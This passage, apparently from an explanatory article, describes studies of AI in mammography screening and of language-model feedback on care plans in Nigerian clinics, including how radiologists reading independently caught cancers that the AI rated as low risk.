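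Researchers can learn some of this without leaving any patient to the AI alone. Lång told Allegretto that her team is running the software on the mammograms from MASAI's control group, whose radiologists never saw its scores. The team can then compare how radiologists read high-risk and low-risk images with and without the AI. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinic assessed both versions without knowing which was which, so the researchers can tell which revisions improved a plan and which made it worse.

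Lehnen's study has the clearest evidence from routine care that people find what an AI misses. The two radiologists found all 13 cancers that the AI had not rated as high risk, including four triple-negative cancers, which are aggressive. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were all of a type that usually grows more slowly. But the radiologists had read these mammograms without seeing the AI's results, so they caught its omissions by making their own diagnosis rather than by reviewing its output. They might have caught fewer if they had seen a low risk score first.
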